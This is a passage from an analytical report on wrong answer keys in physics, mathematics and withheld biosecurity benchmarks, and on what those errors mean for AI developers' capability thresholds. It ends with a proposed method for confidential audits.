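They put each case into one of three categories: benchmark errors, model errors and grader errors. A *benchmark error* is any fault in the question or the official solution, including key errors, ambiguous items and missing assumptions. A *model error* is a wrong answer to a sound question. They counted a faulty question as a benchmark error whatever the model had answered, so a benchmark error does not imply that the model was right.

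For four of the tests, the auditors reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. It had up to five attempts at each HLE and PHYBench question and one at each question in the other tests. Physics doctoral students chose their area of expertise and could skip questions outside it. They read the question, the official solution, GPT-5.6 Sol's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI model. Two students read 196 of the 250 questions, and a third review settled their 56 disagreements.

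For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, one specialist reviewed each selected question regardless of how the model had done on it. The scores in the table are GPT-5.6 Sol's averages over four attempts, except the first CritPt score, which is an average over five.

| Test | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 failed, of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
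| PRISM-Physics | 74 failed, of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 22 failed, of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE, physics | 98 failed, of 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | all 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the marking programs were the main problem. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight *P*. The model answered *P*/(3√6), which equals the key's √6*P*/18, but the program compares how formulas are written, so it gave no marks. UGPhysics, where a language model helps with the marking, had only three such cases.

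#### The HLE questions

On HLE, the auditors attributed 86 of the 98 failures to the benchmark. One of these questions asks for the ratio of 1 − cos θ for two angles between stars. The writer derived the right expression but made an arithmetic error in the last line and entered −√2 as the key. A cosine is never more than 1, so the ratio cannot be negative. The model gave the correct answer, 2 − √2.

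If the auditors are right, at least 43% of HLE's text-only physics questions are faulty, well above the 18% to 30% estimated for chemistry and biology. Part of the difference may be because the auditors counted a question as faulty if it left out any assumption that the answer depended on.

Some of the 86 verdicts were close. Two students reviewed each of 84 HLE questions and disagreed on 24. In all 24 disagreements, one student had chosen benchmark error. At least 62 of the 86 verdicts were therefore uncontested, although 14 HLE questions had only one reviewer. The AI-written preliminary review may also have swayed some students towards the model's answer.

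The rise in the HLE score from 47.3% to 78.7% adds little support for the verdicts. The auditors removed 86 questions that the model had repeatedly failed, and this alone could have raised its score to 82% even if all 86 questions had been sound.

Some failures were plainly the model's own mistakes. One HLE question asks for the sum of three factors. On all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the factors to be 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals.

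#### CMT-Benchmark

CMT-Benchmark gives cleaner evidence, because the auditors reviewed every question, repaired 29, dropped only one and marked answers the same way before and after. The 26-point rise therefore comes almost entirely from changes to the questions and keys.

One of the repaired questions is in the multiple-response format that SecureBio uses. It lists four statements about a simple model of a magnet. The key listed the first and third as correct, while GPT-5.6 Sol chose the first and second. The expert found that the second statement is true and that the third holds only for a different quantity from the one it named. The question also did not specify the number of dimensions. After the repair, the first three statements are true.

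### CritPt

CritPt has 71 challenges, which physicists wrote from their own research. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33 of them span two or more fields. Experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each challenge, according to Epoch AI. Each answer takes a form that a program can check, such as a number, a formula or a Python function.

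Model developers and auditors can read the challenges, but CritPt's makers keep the solutions and run a grading server. Artificial Analysis (2026) explains that withholding the solutions makes it harder for AI developers to game the test. The server returns a total score without showing which answers it accepted, so a user who suspects that a key is wrong cannot tell which one.

The auditors had enough specialists for 56 of the 70 challenges used in scoring. Each specialist checked that the question was complete, solved it, and compared the model's answers with their own. They found faults in 21 challenges, repaired 19 and dropped two. They never saw the official solutions, so the faults they found are all in the questions, and the audit doesn't show how many keys were wrong.

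One faulty challenge asks for the lowest energy of a grid of interacting spins, the tiny magnets inside a material, but does not specify which of two conventions to use for the spin values. The values in one convention are twice those in the other, and each interaction multiplies two of them, so the energy differs by a factor of four. More than 40 hours of review may not catch this omission if the reviewers all use the same convention as the writer.

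#### Where the 55 points came from

GPT-5.6 Sol has three scores on CritPt, and more than one condition changed between the first two.

| Score | Challenges | Questions | Solutions | Marking | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32.3% | 70 | Original | Official | Official server | No agent software |
| 82.6% | 56 | Original | Auditors' | Language model | Yes |
| 87.5% | 54 | 19 repaired, 35 unchanged | Auditors' | Language model | Yes |

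The faulty questions explain the rise from 82.6% (185 of 224 attempts) to 87.5% (189 of 216), since the marking and the source of the solutions stayed the same. Dropping two challenges could account for three of the five percentage points. Even before the repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol must have passed at least 45 of its 84 attempts at the faulty challenges, so it often made the same assumptions as the auditors.

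The increase from 32.3% to 82.6% is ten times larger, and the wording of the questions did not contribute to it. The choice of challenges explains at most 8 of the 50 points. A score of 32.3% means 113 correct attempts out of 350. If all 113 had been on the 56 challenges that the auditors later reviewed, the score on those would have been only 40%. The other 42 points, at least, must come from the solutions, the marking, the tools or chance variation between runs.

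Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, and compare it with the marking errors they found on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. But the published score comes from a model working without agent software, while the auditors let GPT-5.6 Sol use tools through OpenAI's Codex. Some of the challenges are computational, so running code could have helped a lot.

The auditors ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools, so tools cannot explain why its score rose from 17.7% on the original test to 54.6% on the 54 retained challenges. Even if all 62 of its original correct attempts were on those 54 challenges, its original score on them would have been only 23%. More than 30 points of the rise must therefore have a cause other than the choice of challenges. The repairs may account for some of those points, but they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by only about five points.

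The conflict is either between two sets of solutions or between two ways of marking, and the published scores are not enough to tell which. Some official keys may be wrong or depend on an unstated convention, or the server may reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. The auditors may also have accepted wrong answers. Each challenge had only one specialist, who could use AI tools, so a solution might repeat a model's mistake.

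The auditors could narrow this down without anyone publishing a key, by sending the server their own solutions to the 35 challenges in which they found no fault. If the server accepted nearly all of them, the official keys and marking for those challenges would probably be sound. If it rejected half, CritPt's makers would know they had a problem.

#### Corrections and a second version

Anthropic had already corrected CritPt for its own use. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that experts rewrote 31 of the 71 problem statements (44%) because of missing information, ambiguity or typing errors. That share is close to the 38% that the Yale-led team found among its 56 problems. Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version, a figure that Ansari and colleagues quote in support of their own result.

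The scores are weaker evidence than the two counts of faulty questions. Anthropic tested its own model, used another of its models to mark the answers, and does not say in the system card where the reference solutions came from.

CritPt's makers have come closest to replying by releasing a revised dataset, CritPt v2. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* still lists scores on the original, and the best is now 35.7%, by Claude Fable 5.2. When v2 came out, seven leading models solved 30 of its 70 challenges on all five attempts, so each scored at least 43%. But Artificial Analysis lets models run code on v2, so corrections to the test may not explain the whole improvement.

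Artificial Analysis leaves those 30 challenges out of its main index and scores models on the other 40. This is another case of model filtering, and it raises the share of any wrong keys that remain. If four of the 70 keys in v2 were still wrong, and all four were among the 40, their share would rise from 6% to 10%.

### TheoPhysEval

The question writers themselves corrected the keys in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a set of 50 theoretical physics problems with unpublished answers. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some of its parameters. The organisers did not reject a problem just because AI models could solve it.

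GPT-6 Astra, working with web search and code, answered 49 of the 50 correctly. At first it seemed to have failed several of those 49, but the team consulted the experts, which revealed subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every case.

These corrections are more convincing than an outside auditor's objections, because experts had to admit mistakes in their own side's solutions. They could also determine who was right by redoing the calculation. But the published account covers only problems that Astra had seemed to fail, and some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems. A mistake shared by a contributor and Astra could have gone unnoticed.

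Chandra and colleagues tried to prevent grader errors by asking for numbers instead of formulas. One question, for example, gives values for a particle's mass and speed and asks for the rate at which it turns into another kind of particle. An automated check after the final runs still found two problems that did not specify a convention, so the team changed the key to accept each convention the models had used. No model solved the remaining problem, which asks for an equation that produces a given curve. The team admits that its solution plays on the wording of the question.

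These results also give more reason to doubt that CritPt's low scores reflect what models can do. Astra scored 98% on problems that Chandra and colleagues judge to be more advanced on average than CritPt's. However, they based that judgement on reading the two sets of problems, and their agents had tools that models lack on the original CritPt.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, is closer to a withheld biology test because only twelve of its problems are public. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and can see the statements and solutions of all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

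Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI also arranged second reviews of a random sample and found that about 1 in 20 problems needed correcting. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of these flags were valid.

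Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports a still higher final figure, with errors in 42% of the problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. The error rate was no higher in the hardest tier, where 19 of the 50 problems (38%) had errors.

The new rate is about eight times the earlier estimate. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since the 42% could include small repairs as well as fatal errors. But even a third is more than six times 1 in 20. Keys should be easiest to check in mathematics, yet a second round of expert review still missed most of the errors. They were probably found because of AI assistance, since a model can attempt every problem afresh and reviewers can then check those where its answer differs from the key.

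Epoch AI could do this review, and outsiders could not, because Epoch held both the problems and the solutions. It then published the error rate but kept nearly all the problems private.

### What a withheld biology question lacks

The CritPt auditors didn't need the official solutions because they could read the questions and derive the answers. A withheld biology question can be seen only by its makers and the people they choose to show it to, so nobody else can check its answer this way.

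The answer to such a question often cannot be derived either, because it depends on a laboratory observation. A specialist who answers the question again relies on memory, published papers or a new experiment, and the new answer may differ from the key only because the experimental conditions differed.

Other biology answers can be worked out from the question, such as a dilution factor, the length of the DNA fragment between two primers, or the expected ratio of offspring from a cross. Specialists who could see these questions could audit them without the key, as the physicists audited CritPt. For questions that depend on an observation, they would also need to know what evidence the writer relied on, which test makers usually withhold along with the key.

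## What the public error rates imply for withheld biosecurity questions

Recent reports on withheld biology tests give no error rate like the one Epoch AI published for FrontierMath, so readers have to infer one from public tests and models' scores. The best model's score on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test implies that at most about a third of the keys are wrong. The true share could be anywhere from a few per cent up to that limit. That range is too wide for a developer to cite a low score as proof that a model is safe.

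### What developers disclose

Most of the public information about these tests comes from the safety reports of companies that use them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and its GPT-5.6 card, published two months earlier, cover four tests of laboratory knowledge. Reflection AI and Meta describe SecureBio's tests, and Meta also describes its own. ABC-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can carry out biological tasks on a computer, is an exception because its makers published a paper about it, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026).

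| Test | Questions | Who wrote and checked them | Marking | Error rate, adjudication rule or correction log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | Subject-matter experts | Multiple-response | None given |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | PhD-level specialists | Multiple-response | None given |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 279, 322 or 350 | PhD-level virologists, including doctoral candidates | Multiple-response | None given |
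| World-Class Biology | 96, in 46 scenarios | Experts, who also wrote the marking rubrics | Free answers, marked against a rubric | None given |
| ABC-Bench | 3 tasks, with up to 10 versions each | Mostly SecureBio researchers | Programs check the result | Laboratory check of one task |
| OpenAI's tacit-knowledge set | 60 | OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific | Four options | None given, but an expert consensus score of 80% |
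| OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench | 156, from 52 protocols | PhD scientists, then independent experts | Short answer | None given |
| Meta's BioKnowledge Proxy | 300 | Contractor and outside experts | 200 single-response, 100 multiple-response | None given |
| Meta's BioProtocol Proxy | 400, from 60 protocols | Contractor and outside experts | Single-response | None given |

SecureBio and the developers may keep correction logs, but the changing size of the Virology Capabilities Test shows why a public log would help. OpenAI reports 350 questions in the GPT-5.6 card and 322 in the Astra card, while Reflection AI used a second version with 279. Meta ran 101 text-only questions and Reflection AI ran 107. If Meta's came from the 322-question version, the second version has 49 fewer questions with images and at least six more without. SecureBio may have removed questions with wrong keys, or it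 may have retired questions that had leaked or become too easy. Only the removal of wrong keys would suggest that earlier models' scores were too low.

World-Class Biology uses rubrics instead of lists of correct options. Each question's rubric lists what an answer must include and which scientific mistakes it must avoid. A wrong line in the rubric has the same effect as a wrong key. Reflection AI had three language models apply the rubrics and decide by majority vote, so grader errors are also possible.

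OpenAI describes TroubleshootingBench in the most detail. Scientists wrote down protocols they had used themselves, and they had to substantially change several steps in any protocol that came from a publication. They then planted a realistic mistake, described the failed result and asked what had gone wrong. Each protocol has three such questions.

### Why withheld tests could have more wrong keys

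Only the few people with access to withheld questions can report mistakes in them. FutureHouse could challenge HLE's ampule question because anyone could read it, whereas the participants recruited by Zhang and colleagues had to agree not to share SecureBio's questions. Developers who run the tests do notice some faults, such as the dollar signs that Reflection AI removed. A software engineer can spot those, but only a biologist who knows the topic is likely to notice a wrong answer key.

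Few biologists are able to check these answer keys. SecureBio describes World-Class Biology as testing knowledge that only a handful of experts have, and PhD-level biologists average below 14% on it. One expert in SecureBio's comparison answered only two of the test's questions. On the Human Pathogen test, the median expert scores no more than 31%, even on questions matched to their field. If SecureBio asked a second expert of similar ability to solve each question without seeing the key, that expert would confirm only about a third of the answers. A reviewer could instead read the key and its explanation and judge whether they are convincing, but could still miss a plausible mistake.

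Many answer keys also depend on hands-on experience. OpenAI meant the troubleshooting answers in its tacit-knowledge set to be known only to people who have tried the procedure. If a question asks why the bands on a DNA gel curve at the edges, a scientist whose gels did this when they ran too hot will write heat as the answer, while a colleague may have traced the same pattern to salty samples. Both are right about their own gels, and a literature search may not settle which answer belongs in the key.

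The multiple-response format makes these problems worse, because one misjudged statement makes the whole key wrong. Wrong keys are also harder to notice in this format, because a developer who expects low scores has little reason to suspect the keys. Meta's BioKnowledge Proxy has questions in both formats, and all four models that Meta tested scored 31 to 41 percentage points lower on the multiple-response ones. Some drop is normal, since guessing is harder and a model's own mistakes also compound.

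### Why they could have fewer

Much of HLE's high error rate comes from model filtering, which keeps only questions that models fail. None of the reports on the withheld tests describes this step. If their makers did not use it, and their writers were as careful as HLE's chemistry and biology writers, about 3% to 12% of the questions would have wrong keys. That is probably how often those HLE writers made mistakes before filtering, and it is well below HLE's 18% to 30%.

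This estimate applies to questions with one answer, such as those in OpenAI's tacit-knowledge set. In the multiple-response format, if writers misjudged 3% to 6% of statements, about 19% to 35% of questions would have wrong keys, so the benefit of not filtering could disappear.

OpenAI's preference for obscure questions could also select for wrong keys, though less strongly. A question with a wrong key looks obscure because competent people keep failing it. If the makers tested their questions on other scientists and kept those that few could answer, they would have favoured wrong keys, as HLE's platform did.

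The people who wrote the withheld questions probably had better incentives than HLE's contributors. Meta and OpenAI worked with chosen partners and specialists, who had less to gain from a question that merely looked hard. TroubleshootingBench's writers also planted the mistakes themselves, so they know which step they changed. The more likely fault is an ambiguous question, where another step would explain the failed result equally well.

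More careful review should help too, but the reports give little evidence of how careful the reviews were. OpenAI mentions that independent experts reviewed TroubleshootingBench, but not how long they took or whether they solved the questions before seeing the answers. Expert review missed many faults in two benchmarks from other fields, FrontierMath and CritPt.

### The closest public test

ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench about faulty laboratory protocols, is the best public comparison for the withheld troubleshooting tests. It tests the same kind of practical judgement, and OpenAI uses 108 of its questions, rewritten to require short answers, alongside the withheld tests. No audit of its answer keys has been published yet.

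WMDP is closer in subject, and although it also lacks an audit, its scores are more informative than those on the withheld tests. Meta reports that Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b both scored about 86% on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. If the models matched one in ten of the wrong keys, at most about 15% of the keys can be wrong. The limit would be higher if the models had memorized the test. WMDP's questions are mostly about concepts and each has a single answer, so practical questions in the multiple-response format could easily have more errors.

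Of the audited tests, HLE's chemistry and biology questions are the closest match to the withheld ones, because specialists wrote them at a similar level. But applying their 18% to 30% error rate to the withheld questions requires assuming that SecureBio and OpenAI also filtered questions with models and reviewed them as briefly. MMLU's virology questions are an even worse guide, because their wrong keys probably come from careless copying, which cannot affect a newly written test.

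### What the scores rule out

A test's best score limits how many of its answer keys can be wrong. Reflection AI reported a score of 61% on the Human Pathogen test in November 2026, which allows up to 41% of the keys to be wrong. SecureBio's results for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI includes in that model's card, give tighter limits. The table assumes that the best model matches 5% of the wrong keys.

| Test | Best score | Largest possible share of wrong keys |
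|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 68.4% (GPT-5.6) | 33% |
| World-Class Biology | 68.3% (GPT-5.6) | 33% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 60.0% (GPT-5.6) | 42% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, all questions | 55.8% (GPT-6 Astra) | 47% |

These limits are still loose, but GPT-5.6's score suggests that the ceiling on the Human Pathogen test is above 61%, unless SecureBio gave GPT-5.6 an easier version. Reflection AI's five best models clustered at 60% to 61%, and GPT-5.6 scored well above that. The ceiling on the molecular biology test could still be near 60%, since the best models from three developers scored 59.0%, 59.3% and 60.0%.

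#### Why experts score about 31%

Wrong keys can account for less than half of the marks that the median expert loses on the Human Pathogen test. That expert loses at least 69 marks out of 100, but GPT-5.6's score limits wrong keys to about a third of the total. The other lost marks must come from the experts' own mistakes, the difficulty of the questions or the all-or-nothing marking.

ABC-Bench shows that experts can score poorly even when the marking is sound. Liu and colleagues gave biologists with programming experience up to five hours for each task. The biologists averaged 33% on designing DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, and 20% on writing instructions for a laboratory robot. Programs checked both tasks, and some models earned full marks on each, so both were clearly solvable. The experts made mistakes in biological reasoning and in programming. Liu and colleagues suspect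 that many would have done better with their usual design software.

A perfect score shows that a checking program accepts at least some correct answers, but it might also accept wrong ones. Liu and colleagues tested this for the robot task in three experiments. In each, a model wrote the instructions, a robot assembled the DNA, and sequencing confirmed the result. The laboratory version was somewhat easier because a human assistant passed error messages back to the model until the instructions ran.

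The expert scores could therefore come from a hard test with good answer keys or from a somewhat easier test in which up to a third of the keys are wrong. If a third were wrong and experts' answers never matched those keys, an expert who scored 31% would be right on about 46% of the questions with correct keys.

#### What "saturated" means at 48%

In its cards, OpenAI comes closest to estimating a ceiling when it discusses TroubleshootingBench. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0%, slightly below its predecessor, and OpenAI suggests that the test may be saturated and the difference due to noise. If "saturated" means that models have almost reached the highest possible score, the ceiling is only around 50%, and models can't match about half of the reference answers. Wrong keys could cause that, as could valid explanations that the question writer did not think of.

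OpenAI may only mean that the test is no longer useful because models have passed its warning level of 36.4%. In a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher also called many biology tests "pretty much saturated", after noting that models had overtaken experts. SecureBio hopes that its public dashboard will show when tests saturate. But a flat line on a chart could mean either that models have stopped improving or that wrong answer keys are limiting their scores.

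Some evidence suggests that the keys of hard questions are not mostly wrong. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, the same kind of statistics that Land and Bikel used to look for wrong keys. They found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks. Better models would not keep gaining on those difficult tasks if most of the keys were wrong. The tasks that no longer distinguish between models are less reassuring, because a task that every model fails may have a wrong key.

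### The experts' consensus on OpenAI's 60 questions

OpenAI's tacit-knowledge set is the only test in the table with a published figure that might reflect the quality of its keys. Both system cards give a "consensus expert baseline" of 80%, based on the most common expert response to each question. The natural interpretation is that this response matched the key on 48 of the 60 questions. But OpenAI says that it treats the most common response "as correct", which could also mean that this response replaced the key and that individual experts agreed with it 80% of the time. In that case the figure measures agreement among experts, not the accuracy of the original keys.

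On the natural interpretation, the experts' favourite answer differed from the key on 12 questions. This may be because the questions are hard. OpenAI wanted answers that only people with direct experience would know, so colleagues who are guessing can easily outvote the one specialist who has done the work. Some of the 12 keys may also be wrong. When several specialists independently prefer the same answer over the one in the key, a careful editor would check the key.

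GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%, or 90.0% if OpenAI counts its refusals as correct. It matched the key on 38 questions, refused 16 and gave a different answer on 6. If all 12 disputed keys were wrong and Astra never matched a wrong one, at least 6 of the 12 would have to be among the questions it refused, compared with about 3 expected by chance. More likely, some of the 12 keys are right or Astra matched a few wrong ones, which can easily happen with four options per question. The result does not rule out a few wrong keys.

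The difference matters because OpenAI uses the same 80% as its warning level. If the 12 keys really are wrong, a model that answered all 48 valid questions correctly and matched no wrong keys would score exactly 80%. A model that answered 95% of the valid questions correctly, and likewise matched no wrong keys, would score 76% and appear to fall short of the experts. Counting refusals as correct hides this problem, since a refusal then earns the point whether or not the key is right. Astra passed the warning level only because its refusals were counted this way.

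### When an understated score matters

OpenAI adds refusals back to avoid underestimating a model. It makes no similar allowance for wrong keys, but at present this hardly affects its decisions. Astra exceeded the warning levels on three of the four tests of laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI treats it as having High biological capability, which requires safeguards. Correcting wrong keys would tend to raise the scores further and leave the decision unchanged.

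OpenAI's warning levels also offer some protection against wrong keys, because OpenAI bases them on experts' scores. On the virology test, for example, the level is 31%, roughly what the top fifth of experts reached. Wrong keys lower the experts' scores along with the model's, so the warning level falls too. A fixed pass mark of 70%, chosen without testing experts, would stay the same however many keys were wrong.

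On the fourth test, the short-answer version of ProtocolQA, Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% with refusals counted as correct, below the warning level of 54%. If this were the only test, OpenAI might conclude that the model lacked troubleshooting skills, and the quality of the answer key would matter a great deal. Top experts reached 54% with the same key, so a limit on the achievable score cannot fully explain the model's result. But an expert and a model may phrase equally good answers differently, and a grader may recognise one more easily than the other.

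For its higher level, Critical, OpenAI does rely on low scores. No score on its four current tests exceeded the warning level, so OpenAI concluded that Astra does not need the additional safeguards. These tests compare predictions with experimental data instead of experts' answers. In one, the model predicts how well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will package their contents. GPT-5.6 Sol's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.529 with the measurements, below the warning level of 0.600. Noise in the measurements can lower scores on such a test, much as wrong answer keys do on others. If two repeats of the experiment correlated at only 0.5, even perfect predictions would reach a correlation of only about 0.7.

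Anthropic is in a similar position. It judges that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, so an understated score on a test of that ability would change little. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In an outside review, MCNAIR notes that Anthropic's assessment now concentrates on this second judgement. Wrong answer keys are dangerous for that judgement to the extent that Anthropic bases it on tests with keys, but Anthropic also has other evidence. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, it used expert red teaming, in which specialists probe the model directly, and trials of how much the model helped people.

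Such trials also need marking schemes, which secrecy can affect. Reflection AI asked 20 people without scientific training to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, half using its Beam model and half using Kimi K3. A specialist marked the plans against 14 indicators. The experts who designed the scheme had deliberately left out several important indicators so that the scheme would not be a hazard. All but three participants scored zero. With so many zeros, the scores could provide little information about the difference between the models, however good the marking was.

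#### Meta's release of Code World Model

Meta's decision to release Code World Model shows how the same score can support a weak argument or a fairly strong one. The model scored 31.2% on the Human Pathogen test, nearly the same as the experts' 31%. The table shows how Meta's scores would change if some of the answer keys were wrong and nobody's answers matched them.

| Test-taker | Reported score | True accuracy if 10% of keys are wrong | True accuracy if 30% of keys are wrong |
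|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 31.2% | 35% | 45% |
| Experts | 31.0% | 34% | 44% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 33.2% | 37% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.4% | 44% | 56% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.1% | 53% | 69% |

Suppose Meta had a rule that any model with a true accuracy above 40% needed safeguards. Code World Model's reported accuracy of 31.2% is well below that limit, but its true accuracy would be above it if more than 22% of the keys were wrong. The published information about this test doesn't rule that out, so the low score alone wouldn't show that the model was under the limit.

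Meta argued instead that the release would add little to the risk from models that anyone could already download. That argument holds if even one comparable open model is at least as capable, and gpt-oss-120b scored 17 points higher. Code World Model could actually be the more capable of the two only if gpt-oss-120b matched far more of the wrong keys. With 30% of the keys wrong, gpt-oss-120b's match rate on them would have to be 56 percentage points higher than Code World Model's, which is very hard to believe on a private test in the multiple-response format. The two-point gap between Code World Model and Qwen3-Coder is too small to show which is more capable, but Meta's conclusion does not depend on it.

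The comparison does not show how capable the existing open models are, and they have become more capable. Meta's strongest comparison model scored 48% on the Human Pathogen test in its May 2026 report. In November, Reflection AI compared Beam with twelve open models that scored between 48% and 61%, and again concluded that the release would add no material risk. Wrong keys would not undermine that conclusion, because Beam led the next model by only 0.3 points, but they would change the estimate of the existing risk. The best of those twelve models answers 67% of the valid questions correctly if a tenth of the keys are wrong, and 87% if three tenths are.

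## Measuring key errors without publishing the questions

SecureBio could find out how many keys on its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test are wrong without publishing any of the questions. The test has only 100 questions, so a small group of specialists could check all of them under a confidentiality agreement.

### A confidential audit, step by step

1. The test's makers freeze one version of the test. The auditors write down what will count as a key error, an ambiguous item and a disputed item, and publish these rules before they see any questions.
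2. Somebody outside the test's team draws a random sample from the full list of questions.
3. Two or three specialists who had no part in writing or reviewing the questions answer each one in the sample. They work separately and do not see the key, the explanation or any model's answer.
4. The auditors compare these answers with the key and set aside every question on which at least one specialist differs from it.
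5. The question's author replies in writing to each objection and cites evidence. An adjudicator who does not work for the test's makers then decides whether the key is wrong, the question is ambiguous, experts really disagree or the specialist made a mistake.
6. The auditors publish the number of questions with each verdict, the interval around each rate and the rule they used to settle disagreements.

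The adjudicator also needs a way to leave a question undecided. When Zhai and colleagues left an HLE question uncertain, they labelled it with the source of the uncertainty and the kind of specialist who could resolve it. A confidential audit could publish a count of these labels. It should also publish the error rate from before the authors' replies, because replies and discussion usually lower that rate by clearing questions of suspected errors, as they did in the HLE organisers' review.

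SecureBio's tests are hard to audit this way because specialists rarely match the whole key to a question. If three experts each matched 31% of the keys on the Human Pathogen test and made their mistakes independently, all three would match the key on only about 3 of the 100 questions, and the adjudicator would have to examine the other 97.

Recording a verdict on each statement reduces the adjudicator's work. An expert who matches 31% of seven-statement questions matches about 85% of the individual statements, so each expert would object to about 100 of 700 statements. Many of the experts' objections would concern the same statements, and the adjudicator could settle each one without reopening the whole question.

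SecureBio's baseline experts took 15 to 30 minutes per question. At that pace, three specialists who each worked through 100 questions would need 75 to 150 hours in total, plus time for adjudication.

### How many questions to check

If auditors find 12 key errors in a random sample of 100 questions, the best estimate of the error rate is 12%. A standard formula for the 95% interval, known as Wilson's, is:

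(*x* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*x*(1 − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

*x* is the share of errors in the sample, *n* is the number of questions in it, and *z* is 1.96. With 12 errors in 100 questions, the interval runs from 7% to 20%. If models match almost none of the wrong keys, the test's ceiling is between 80% and 93%.

A large test could still have wrong keys for about 5% of its questions even if a random sample of 60 questions contains no errors. At that error rate, the chance of drawing such a sample is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%.

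Most withheld biology tests are small enough to check in full, which removes sampling error. OpenAI's tacit-knowledge set, for example, has only 60 questions, so specialists could check them all. Checking half of a 200-question test, such as the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, also reduces the uncertainty. If specialists found 12 errors in 100 questions, the interval for the whole test's error rate would narrow to between 8% and 18%, because only the other 100 questions would still be unchecked.

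None of these intervals accounts for errors that the auditors miss. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, the first estimate was that 7% of FrontierMath problems were faulty, counting fatal ambiguities, wrong keys and faulty checking programs. Epoch AI later found that 42% were faulty.

Auditors can estimate how many wrong keys they miss by having two teams check the same sample separately. Suppose Team A finds 12 wrong keys, Team B finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. Team A caught 8 of Team B's 10, or 80%. If it caught the same share of all the wrong keys, the sample contains 12 / 0.8, or 15. The true number is probably higher, because an error that is easy for one team to spot tends to be easy for the other.

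### Checking only the questions that models miss

Auditors can save work by starting with the questions on which a strong model's answer differs from the key. For example, on a 200-question test with 20 wrong keys, the best model might match 120 keys, one of them wrong. The other 19 wrong keys would then be among the 80 questions where the model and the key disagree. Auditors who read only those 80 could find nearly every error with 40% of the work.

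Finding 19 errors in the 80 questions reviewed gives a rate of 24%, which overstates the test's true rate of 10% because wrong keys are concentrated among the questions a strong model fails. Dividing the 19 errors by all 200 questions instead gives 9.5%, but this is a minimum, since nobody has checked the other 120.

Checking a random sample of those 120 gives an upper limit. If the auditors read 40 of them and find no errors, probably no more than about 7 of the 120 have wrong keys. The rate for the whole test is then between 9.5% and 13%, and the auditors have read 120 questions in total instead of all 200.

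Specialists who know they are reading only questions a model failed may start to expect wrong keys. If the auditors mix in the extra 40 questions, the specialists can't tell which questions are under suspicion. The extra questions can also reveal mistakes that models share with the writer, as may have happened with HLE's question about ampules.

### Audits by mathematicians and psychologists

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians wrote and checked 100 research-level questions, mostly at a three-day workshop in May 2026. Each contributor first entered a question and its answer, and five AI models attempted it. If no more than three models matched the answer, the contributor had to write out a full solution. The solution was not used in scoring, only to make the contributor think the derivation through. In several cases, contributors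 found a mistake while writing the solution and corrected the answer.

Three rounds of checks followed. First, contributors could read each other's questions alongside the models' answers, and their discussions exposed both minor and major errors. An AI model then reviewed every question and flagged 16 possible problems. After exchanging emails with the authors, the organisers removed 3 questions and had 12 others revised, most only slightly. Finally, authors rechecked the questions that no model had solved.

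Authors corrected four more answers as further model runs came in. Three of the new answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's, but the fourth matched neither the model's answer nor the old key, so adopting the model's answers would have replaced one wrong key with another. These four errors had remained after a written solution, open discussion among specialists and the AI review. Few errors are likely to remain now, because by September 2026 at least one model had matched the key on 99 of the 100 questions.

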